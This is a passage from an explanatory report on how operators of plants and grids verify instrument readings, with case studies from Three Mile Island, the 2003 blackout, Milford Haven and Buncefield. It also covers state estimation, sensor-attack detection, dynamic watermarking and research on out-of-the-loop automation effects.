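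Collecting more data can help, but operators also need it quickly. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, describes rooftop solar, home batteries and electric cars as "largely invisible" on local networks, although households installed nearly half a million batteries in a single year. PV Tech's *Australian Energy Market Commission proposes 20-year distribution planning framework* (2026) reported the AEMC's draft rule of April 2026, which has since been followed by a final one. Local network companies must report more consistent data and publish plans that look 20 years ahead. This should help them decide where to build, since planners can use data that are months old, but an operator needs data within minutes when a cloud approaches Adelaide.

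Data can also go missing just when an accident begins. At Three Mile Island in 1979, several instruments went off scale because designers had not built them for accident conditions. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, where operators could not see them from their normal positions.

### A light that showed the command

When the relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed and disregarded other signs, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

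The company had installed the light to supply missing data after the relief valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier, but the light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. In the terms of the rank test, it repeated part of u, the commands, instead of adding a row to C, so operators could learn no more from it than from knowing what the control system was supposed to do.

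IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes of the accident and notes that a "command to close" signal is "not an adequate proxy" for one. The light accurately showed the signal but misled operators about the valve. A label such as "close signal sent" might have prevented the misunderstanding, but the operators would still not have known the valve's position. For that they needed a sensor on the valve or a measurement of the flow in the pipe beyond it.

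### Alarms that fail silently

Alarms let operators supervise far more equipment than they could watch, but only if the absence of an alarm means that nothing is wrong. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled shortly after 14:14. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into the power failure that followed, found that most of the control system continued to collect accurate data. To use the data without alarms, the operators would have had to search screen after screen, and they had no reason to do so because they did not know that the alarms had failed.

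FirstEnergy's operators did receive warnings by telephone. At 14:32, the neighbouring company AEP called about a shared high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. The operators had no record of it. When AEP called again at 15:19, an operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. The operator was relying on the alarm system to dismiss evidence that the system itself was faulty. By then, FirstEnergy had lost another major line, which touched a tree at 15:05. A second failed in the same way at 15:32, and the shared line failed for good at 15:41.

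FirstEnergy's technical staff knew about the computer trouble but did not tell the operators. The main computer running the alarm software failed at 14:41. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the technical staff, who restarted the main computer at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed that every expected program was running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

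Another clue was on the control room's paper charts, where the pens drew flat lines at the last valid values while both computers were down. The Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the technical staff that nothing seemed to be updating. The cascade of failures that blacked out much of the region began about 24 minutes later.

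Better information might have made a difference, because the Task Force's modelling indicates that disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the next important line in service. The Task Force also notes that an alarm system can warn operators of its own failure, which FirstEnergy's could not do. One method is to send a test alarm every minute and have a separate device sound a buzzer if the alarm does not arrive. The device must not depend on the computer it is checking. The test alarm should travel all the way to the operator's desk, because a check that only confirmed that the program was running would have passed at 15:08, when the alarms were still not working.

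### Too many alarms

Too many alarms can also prevent operators from seeing the state of a system. Designers usually set a limit for each quantity separately, but a single fault can push many connected quantities past their limits at once. Suppose 20 alarms arrive each minute and an operator can deal with five a minute. After ten minutes, 150 are waiting, and an operator who takes them in order will need another half an hour to reach the newest. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind, then jammed and lost some of the record. The control room's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

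The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 involved almost the same fault as the stuck outlet on the tank. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A thunderstorm disrupted several parts of the refinery that morning, and staff tried to keep one unit running when they should have shut it down. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed for it. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began.

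HSE blames the false valve reading on poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments. Operators can sometimes detect a false reading by comparing it with others, but this was difficult because there were so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively, and because the screens gave no overview of the process. To notice that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it, a person has to see both flows together, ideally with the level beside them. Someone who sees the flows on separate screens, between alarms, must remember one while looking for the other.

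To solve this, the operators needed fewer alarms, ranked by urgency, and a screen that grouped related readings, rather than more sensors. Filtering alarms is risky, though, because a rule that hides an alarm as a consequence of another fault may also hide it when it has a different cause. Moving low-priority alarms to a list that operators can still consult is therefore safer than deleting them.

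### Correct readings that operators could not interpret

An operator can fail to understand even a few correct readings. At Three Mile Island, the control room displayed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls, so the two readings together showed that the water was turning to steam. But no instrument combined them. The operators were broadly familiar with boiling in the reactor core but had no specific training in its dangers.

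The operators at Three Mile Island judged how much water was in the reactor from the level in an auxiliary tank, the pressuriser. With the relief valve stuck open, that level could rise even as the reactor lost water. Because the reading was high, they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Investigators concluded that the stuck valve would not have damaged the core if the operators had left this supply alone. A second sensor showing the same high level in the pressuriser would only have made them more confident.

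A computer could have compared the temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure and displayed the difference as one number. Operators also needed to learn what a rising level and falling pressure could mean together, which others in the industry already knew. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply because the level was rising. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and closing a second valve after about 20 minutes stopped the leak without serious harm. The reactor's manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but neither told other plants how their operators should respond to a similar failure.

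## How can an operator check that a reported state is true?

An operator who doubts a reading can compare it with other readings, add sensors, find evidence that reaches the control room by another route, or make a small change and watch the response. A check is useful only when its result would be different if the reading were false, so a second screen that takes its data from the same frozen meter does not help.

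### Comparing readings with each other

The easiest check uses readings that the control room already has. Suppose the tank's gauge is accurate to about 5 cubic metres and read 700 an hour ago. Since then the meters have shown 120 cubic metres flowing in and 100 flowing out, so the gauge should now read about 720. If the outlet is really shut, the gauge will read about 820, and the difference of 100 is too large to be gauge error.

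Grid operators make this comparison across a whole network at once, using a method called state estimation. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, set out the standard linear version, which starts from this model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is a list of m readings, x is the state (n unknown quantities), H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is random measurement error. On a grid, the state is typically the phase angle of the voltage at each junction. There are usually more readings than unknowns, so no state fits all the readings exactly. The computer therefore looks for the state that makes this sum as small as possible:

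Σ (zᵢ − Hᵢx)² / σᵢ²

Hᵢ is the row of H for reading i, and σᵢ is that reading's typical error (its standard deviation). Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate instruments more weight. The solution, called the weighted least-squares estimate, is x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z, where R is a diagonal matrix of the σᵢ². It exists only if the readings determine the state, which is a form of observability. The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, so the computer finds the estimate by repeated approximation.

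A reading's residual, zᵢ − Hᵢx̂, is the difference between the reading and the value predicted from the estimate. Grid operators use the chi-squared test to decide whether the residuals are too large. The computer divides each residual by σᵢ, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the readings contain only random error, the total follows a known distribution that depends on m − n, the number of spare readings. The readings fail the test when the total exceeds a threshold, often set so that readings with only random error fail 5 per cent of the time.

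For the tank, the unknowns are the volume an hour ago, the hour's inflow and the hour's outflow. There are four readings, because the gauge counts twice, and each has a typical error of 5. The table gives H, the readings with the outlet shut, and the best fit:

| Reading | Starting volume | Inflow | Outflow | Value shown | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge an hour ago | 1 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 725 | −25 |
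| Gauge now | 1 | 1 | −1 | 820 | 795 | +25 |
| Inflow meter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 120 | 145 | −25 |
| Outflow meter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 75 | +25 |

The total is 4 × (25 / 5)² = 100. The 5 per cent threshold with one spare reading is 3.84, so the readings fail the test by a wide margin.

The failed test shows that something is wrong, but not what. The fit spreads one meter's error over all four readings, and its estimate of the outflow, 75, is still far from the true value of zero. All four residuals are the same size, so no instrument stands out. The operator would see the same numbers if the outlet were open and 220 cubic metres had flowed in past a faulty inflow meter. On a large grid, where many readings overlap, the faulty meter often has the largest residual, so engineers can drop its reading and repeat the fit.

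A computer that runs the 5 per cent test every minute on healthy data will raise about 72 false alarms a day. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more faults. Even at 5 per cent, the tank's readings must disagree by about 20 cubic metres to fail the test, so a leak of 10 cubic metres an hour would usually go unnoticed in the first hour.

The test also depends on a correct model. Li and colleagues give the example of three junctions joined in a triangle by identical lines. In the linear model, the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C must equal the flow from A to C, so flows of 40, 20 and 60 megawatts are consistent. If a breaker opens on the line from B to C, this rule no longer applies. With supply and demand unchanged, the 20 megawatts that reached C through B must come directly from A, and the flows become 20, 0 and 80. Correct readings of these flows would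 fail the test if the computer's model still showed the breaker as closed.

### False readings that agree

Suppose the gauge is also wrong, and reads 720 when the tank holds 820. The readings are 700, 720, 120 and 100, so every residual is zero and the test passes. An operator who dips the tank, by lowering a measuring tape into it, will find 820. The display implies that the tank will fill in 280 / 20 = 14 hours, but it will actually fill in 180 / 120 = 1.5 hours.

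The errors here are −100 on the gauge and +100 on the outflow meter, exactly the changes that an extra 100 cubic metres of real outflow would cause. In general, if the errors have the form Hc for some list of numbers c, the readings become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

A healthy system in state x + c would give these same readings. The state estimate shifts by c but every residual stays the same, so changing the threshold does not help.

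Two unrelated faults will rarely produce readings that match this closely, but faults with a common cause can. If a computer fault makes the control room display yesterday's data for the whole site, the readings will agree with each other because they were all true yesterday.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to the full alternating-current equations. A residual test measures only how far the readings are from some physically possible set of readings. In one group of simulations, a chi-squared test set to accept 95 per cent of healthy data also accepted 92 to 97 per cent of false data that obeyed the physics. A machine-learning detector accepted 95 to 98 per cent. It did no better because it had learned to check the same kind of consistency. When only some of the meters on a small test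 network could be false, the chi-squared test caught more false data as the number of false meters fell, and it improved sharply below a certain number. Protecting some of the meters can therefore help even if a company cannot protect them all.

Li and colleagues built a detector for smaller errors of this kind. It learns from recent data which combinations of readings normally stay near zero, and raises an alarm when one grows. In simulations of four networks with 14 to 118 junctions, it responded clearly to the false data on every network, while each of the four machine-learning detectors compared with it did poorly on at least one. It became unreliable when random noise exceeded roughly the normal level for grid instruments. The detector can work because false data are rarely perfectly consistent, but it would miss an error of exactly Hc, which would leave its combinations unchanged too.

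### How many sensors are enough?

An operator can detect one false reading by comparing two sensors that measure the same thing, but needs a third to correct it. If one gauge on a tank reads 720 and another reads 820, the operator knows that at least one is wrong but not which. If a third gauge also reads 820, the operator can go with the majority, provided that no more than one gauge is wrong.

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi worked out the general rule for systems that change over time. When up to s sensors may be wrong by any amount and in any pattern, the state can be recovered if and only if every two different states would give different readings on more than 2s sensors. Later work uses the equivalent condition that the system must stay observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

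The number is 2s rather than s because the operator doesn't know which sensors to remove. Suppose two states would give the same readings on every sensor except two. The operator may see one of those two sensors match the first state and the other match the second. Either state could produce these readings if one of the two sensors were wrong, and no calculation can tell which state the system is in. False readings from half the sensors or more therefore cannot always be corrected, since removing twice that number would leave no sensors.

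If the flows are steady, one gauge and one flow meter on either pipe make the tank observable. To correct any single false instrument, the rule requires that at least one of each remain after any two instruments are removed, so even this simple tank needs three gauges and three flow meters. With the tank's present three instruments, the operator cannot even detect every fault that affects only one of them. For example, a gauge that has always read 100 cubic metres too low will still rise and fall by the amounts calculated from the flow meters.

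The proof assumes that the system is linear, that the engineers know its equations exactly, that the readings contain no random noise, and that the same sensors stay wrong throughout. With noise, a small error can look like an ordinary fluctuation. Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computing, since 5 false sensors among 20 could be any of 15,504 combinations.

*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the rule to actuators that do not carry out their commands, which would include the stuck outlet valve. If up to s sensors and r actuators may be wrong, the sensors left after removing any 2s must be enough to determine the state without knowing what any 2r of the actuators are doing. The paper also presents a search method designed to reduce the computation.

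In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Liu (2025) argues that the limit of half the sensors is too cautious. Liu's first theorem shows only that the true state is one of several candidates, and Liu accepts that nobody can identify it if it appears only once. A second theorem gives conditions under which it appears more than once. Suppose five gauges read 820, 820, 640, 710 and 905. The two that agree are probably right, even though they are a minority. But if the other three had all stuck at 700, the largest group would be wrong. Liu's method can therefore help when faults are unrelated, but the limit still holds in the worst case.

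How well extra sensors confirm a reading depends on how many of them can fail together. Three gauges of the same model, cleaned by the same technician and wired to the same computer, may be little better than one.

### Evidence by another route

An independent check uses evidence about the state that does not depend on the equipment, software or assumptions being checked. It doesn't have to be very accurate. A measurement to within 50 cubic metres is enough to distinguish 720 from 820, if it does not share the gauge's fault.

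For a valve, a position sensor is better evidence than a light that shows only the command sent to the valve, as the light at Three Mile Island did. The sensor can still mislead if it is attached to the motor and the shaft between the motor and the valve has broken. A flow meter downstream of the valve measures the effect the operator cares about, and an operator who has both instruments can compare their readings.

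A second sensor is more independent if it works on a different physical principle. For example, a pressure sensor at the bottom of a water tank can still measure the level when a float jams on its cable, because it measures the weight of the water above it. A separate wire to the control room protects against network faults, and a dial that does not depend on the main computer protects against display faults. A second opinion from a person or an AI agent adds nothing if it is based on the same display.

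An operator can check without relying on the instruments by sending someone to look at the valve or dip the tank. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) suggests dipping and close supervision as temporary measures where a company cannot confirm that its level switches work. But a visit takes time, may be dangerous if the tank is about to overflow, and gives the level at only one moment. Technicians can also misread a tape or go to the wrong tank.

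### Test commands

An operator can also test a reading by causing a small change and checking that the reading responds. At the water works, the operator might cut the inflow by 40 cubic metres an hour for half an hour. A working gauge should then read 20 cubic metres lower than it otherwise would have, which is four times its typical error. A frozen gauge or a display repeating old data will not respond. The test should be harmless if something goes wrong. On a filling tank, cutting the inflow is safer than closing the outlet and checking for a faster rise, because the outlet might not open again.

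Dynamic watermarking runs this test automatically and continuously. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and keeps them secret, because an intruder who knew when the operators would make a test change could fake the response. One motive for the method was Stuxnet, a computer worm found in 2010 that made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin too fast. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop, so neither the alarm software nor the staff saw anything unusual.

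*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) gives the method for a system with one measured quantity y:

y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) + w(t)

In a simple system, the true state y follows y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) + w(t+1), where a and b are known, w is random noise, and the command u is the planned command plus a secret random change. The controller uses the sensor's reports, z, to calculate z(t+1) − az(t) − bu(t). If the reports are true, the remainder is only the noise, which has a known average square and is unrelated to the secret changes. If the reports are a replayed recording, they contain the effects of old secret changes instead of the current ones, so the remainder includes the effects of both as well as the noise. Its average square triples if the secret changes affect y as much as the noise does and the planned commands are the same as before.

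Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that the method works even if every sensor gives false readings and those readings are coordinated. The proof assumes that the actuators are trustworthy, the communication network is secure, and the plant is linear with known and constant behaviour. Satchidanandan and Kumar acknowledge that real plants are not linear. Under these assumptions, distortion can go undetected only if its average power is zero in the long run. Because this is a long-run average, a short falsification could do damage before a statistical test detects it. The method can also detect ordinary faulty sensors, because it doesn't distinguish malice from breakdown.

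The secret changes push the process slightly away from its target. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains that larger changes generally make detection easier and control worse, so a designer can limit the loss of performance and look for the changes that most improve detection within that limit. In simulations of a nonlinear system, *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) also reports better detection when the designer accepts a greater loss of performance.

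Another approach is to vary the size of the changes. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a program to keep the changes small in normal operation and increase them when the readings look suspicious. They tested it on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a real stepper motor. The program detected replayed data quickly and balanced detection, energy use and control better than the alternatives they tested, including changes of a fixed size. However, engineers must first fit a model to data from normal operation and tune the program for each process. A stepper motor also responds far faster than a tank of water, so the detection times would not apply to a water works.

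Test commands show whether a reading responds, but not whether it is accurate. A tank gauge that always reads 100 cubic metres too low will still respond correctly to every change in inflow. An operator could find the error by dipping the tank.

### Buncefield and the untested backup

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, although it had a gauge and an independent switch to stop it from overfilling. The official account of the causes is *Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two British regulators responsible for major accident hazards.

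Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, had been filling with petrol from a pipeline since 18:50 the previous evening. At 03:05 its gauge stuck, and the display showed a constant level while petrol kept arriving. All three of the gauge's alarms used the same reading, so none sounded, and the operators usually relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. At 05:37, petrol began to spill from the roof vents. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 06:00, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but IChemE records 43 minor injuries and the evacuation of about 2,000 people.

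Comparing the tank's level with the flow into it could have exposed the stuck gauge. The pipeline's flow rate was 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, so about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered the tank between 03:05 and 05:37, while the gauge showed no rise. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. But the operators had no independent reading of the flow in that pipeline, and nobody told them when it increased to 900 cubic metres an hour. They had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

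The independent switch should have worked even with the gauge stuck. It sat above the gauge's alarm levels and was meant to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. When the tank's floating lid reached the switch, it would lift a weight, which would raise a magnet and trigger the shutdown. A technician could test the switch without filling the tank by raising a lever that moved the magnet. The lever then had to return to horizontal, and a padlock was supposed to keep it from dropping lower, where the magnet could not trigger the switch.

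Nobody had fitted the padlock. The manufacturer had not explained its purpose, and the company that installed the switch apparently thought it was there to stop tampering. Without the padlock, the lever was left after each test in the disabled position or free to fall into it. HSE warned in its alert that such a switch could appear to work normally when tested and still be inoperative in use. Moving the lever up during the test proved that the magnet and alarm circuit worked, but not where the lever would be afterwards.

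Backups usually need frequent testing because they can fail without anyone noticing. If a switch breaks once in ten years on average and a technician tests it every year, it will be broken for about six months before anyone finds out, or 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. At Buncefield, more frequent tests would not have solved the problem, because each one could disable the switch again. The manufacturer later added a pin to stop the switch's lever from falling below the horizontal. A test has to cover as much of the path from the physical event to the final action as is practical, and someone has to confirm afterwards that the equipment is back in service.

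Managers had also missed repeated warnings about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Operators sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, who never established the cause. The operators did not record every failure, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The regulators noted that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site depend more on the other. The emergency "stop" button on the operators' screen had never been connected. Several operators did not know this, and the contractor had not tested the button.

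The board that investigated the accident recommended independent, automatic overflow prevention in its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*. According to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*, the aim was to avoid relying on a person to hear an alarm and act on it. The board also wanted sites to replace simple level switches with sensors designed to fail safely. Such an automatic system still needs a test that would reveal a missing padlock.

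### Checks in order of strength

This section lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. The delays are estimates for the tank, and the order could change at another plant.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare existing readings | An instrument that conflicts with the others | False readings that agree | Low, mostly software | About 25 minutes |
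| Add similar sensors | One false reading with two sensors, and which one it is with three | Faults that affect them all | Purchase and upkeep | Almost none once installed |
| Make a test change | Frozen or replayed readings | A constant error | A small disturbance to the process | About half an hour |
| Use a different type of sensor with its own wiring | Faults in the first sensor, its network or its display | The backup's own failure, if nobody tests it | Purchase, wiring and regular tests | Almost none once installed |
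| Send someone to dip the tank and inspect the valve | Almost any instrument or network fault | Human mistakes and later changes | Staff time and sometimes danger | Perhaps an hour |

A computer can compare readings continuously, and a mismatch can prompt the operator to use a slower check, such as a dip or a test change. Where false readings might agree, there would be no mismatch to prompt the operator, so these checks need a schedule. The faster the tank can fill, the more often they are needed. A daily dip would find a gauge that has slowly drifted, but if the outlet stuck shut with 120 cubic metres an hour flowing in, the tank could overflow long before the next dip.

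## How well do people notice failures and take over?

People who have been watching automation do a task often respond to its failure more slowly or less accurately than people who have been doing the task by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It limits the value of even a good check on a reading, because someone still has to notice the mismatch and act on it.

One proposed cause is weaker situation awareness. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. An operator who no longer sets the tank's inflow may know that the tank holds 700 cubic metres but not how fast the level is rising. Another proposed cause is complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it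 has worked for a long time. Other proposed causes are underload, which means having so little to do that attention drifts, and loss of skill, which develops over months or years without practice and was central to Bainbridge's argument.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to rely on what an automated system reports or recommends instead of examining other evidence. An operator may do nothing because no alarm has sounded, as at FirstEnergy in 2003, or may follow bad advice, such as a recommendation to open the inlet of a tank that is nearly full. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and finds that people tend not to examine the data on their screens thoroughly. It also describes a laboratory experiment in which participants felt they were contributing too little and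 intervened more often than necessary when the automation was much better at the task than they were.

### What 18 experiments found

Much of the case that more automation makes takeovers worse rests on a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Automation has a higher degree if it does more of a task or also does later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

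Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

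| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve normal performance and reduce workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence is strongest for normal performance. More automation worsened performance after a failure in only five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Tau measures only how consistent an effect is, so −0.34 does not indicate how many seconds people lost or how many failures they missed.

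The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only collects or analyses information with automation that helps to choose actions. Tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a failure, although only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people stay more aware of what a process is doing when they choose the actions themselves. At the water works, this would favour a computer that warns that the tank is filling too fast over one that also decides what to do.

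### An experiment with 204 students

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of automation directly. In the experiment, 204 students in Western Australia did a simplified air traffic control job. They had to find conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that would fly too close together, and make one aircraft in each pair climb.

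The researchers randomly assigned 102 students to each degree of automation. At the lower degree, the computer highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the students had to judge which were conflicts and resolve those themselves. At the higher degree, the computer resolved conflicts by itself. Each student worked through three half-hour sessions containing 30 conflicts in total. The computer handled 24 correctly, a reliability of 80 per cent, and missed six, which the student had to find and resolve unaided.

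Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the computer missed, a moderate effect equal to a little under half of the typical spread between students (d = 0.46). The groups did not differ significantly in the share of these conflicts they resolved. However, students with less automation intervened more often in pairs that would have passed safely.

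The simulation paused every three minutes so that students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues compared each student's ratings shortly before a failure with that student's own average. For each point that workload rose above the average, the odds of resolving the missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A one-point rise would take a student with an 80 per cent chance (odds of 4 to 1) down to about 70 per cent (2.3 to 1). The odds fell by a factor of 1.40 for each one-point rise in fatigue and rose by a factor of 1.36 for each one-point rise in trust. Students who were generally more tired also resolved fewer conflicts. With both groups combined, none of the ratings predicted how quickly students responded.

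These results do not fit several of the proposed causes. Students missed more conflicts when their workload was high, but underload should have made them miss more when it was low. They also missed fewer as their trust rose, whereas complacency should have led them to miss more. Their skills could hardly have faded in 90 minutes. Weaker situation awareness could explain the 12-second delay, but Griffiths and colleagues did not measure it.

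The findings about trust and fatigue also differ between experiments. In 2022, the same team tested 102 other students with the higher degree of automation. Rising trust slowed their responses, especially among students who already trusted the system more than others did, and workload had no effect. Rising fatigue made the least tired students faster. The 2025 experiment reproduced none of these results, so a plant has little basis yet for using ratings of trust, workload or fatigue to predict which operators will respond badly. The finding that people respond more slowly with more automation is better supported, because it agrees with the meta-analysis.

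### Do professional crews behave the same way?

A student experiment with random assignment can show that the degree of automation caused a difference, but not how large the difference would be in a control room. Griffiths's students had about an hour of training, worked alone and met a failure every 15 minutes on average. Professional operators know their plant, work with colleagues and follow procedures, all of which should help. But their automation may run for years without a serious failure, which gives them far more time to become complacent and lose skills.

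Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and they performed worse in normal operation with more automation. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure. It tested working air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation made no difference.

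In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, but the researchers did not find the expected changes in workload or in performance after a failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

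Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis disagreed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, argued that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The automation helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. A valve in that system failed while the automation kept working, and working automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the test of situation awareness asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the pattern the lumberjack effect predicts.

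Both sides may be right, because a fault in the plant differs from a fault in the automation. If the tank's controller correctly reports that the outlet has stuck, more automation may help the operator respond. If the controller relies on the frozen meter, the operator has to notice that the automation is wrong. The nuclear experiment is reassuring only about the first case.

### Evidence from control rooms

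In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether operators would respond correctly to alarms, using only data that a control room could record without attaching sensors to anyone. Their 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The analysis covered 87 of the participants.

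About 72 per cent of the takeover attempts succeeded, so always predicting success would have been right that often. The best statistical model classified 89.5 per cent of the outcomes correctly and identified 78 per cent of the failures. The number of alarms was the most useful predictor. The time participants took to switch from automatic to manual control did not help predict the outcome, which is a reason not to judge operators by reaction time alone.

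However, the alarm count is limited as a warning because it covers the whole exercise, including alarms caused by the participants' own mistakes. To send help in time, a supervisor would need a model that works with data from the first few minutes.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. Because power generation has become more volatile, balancing the grid takes more active work, and the operators considered automation essential. But they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need, and past experience of outdated systems and too many tools made them hesitant. The survey can identify these worries, but it can't show how well operators would take over. *Being in Control*, a thesis on grid operators' work, also describes a shift from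 monitoring to action, but reports that automation is likely to make the work more passive and system failures harder to handle.

### How quickly do skills fade?

Some direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by detecting possible growths. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies that experienced staff in Poland performed without AI, some before they began using it routinely and some after, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025).

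Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these unassisted procedures before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent several months afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall, so the true effect could be small or quite large. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

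The study was observational, and although the analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, other things may have changed during the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Automation may also affect beginners differently. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally.

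The Polish doctors were still performing colonoscopies and had given up only part of the search for growths. An operator whose plant runs automatically may go much longer without practising any part of a task, and so could plausibly lose as much skill or more. But searching a video image is different from diagnosing a plant, so the doctors' decline cannot be used to estimate how much skill operators would lose. The figures also do not show how much practice would restore the lost skill, or how often people would need it.

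### Which remedies work?

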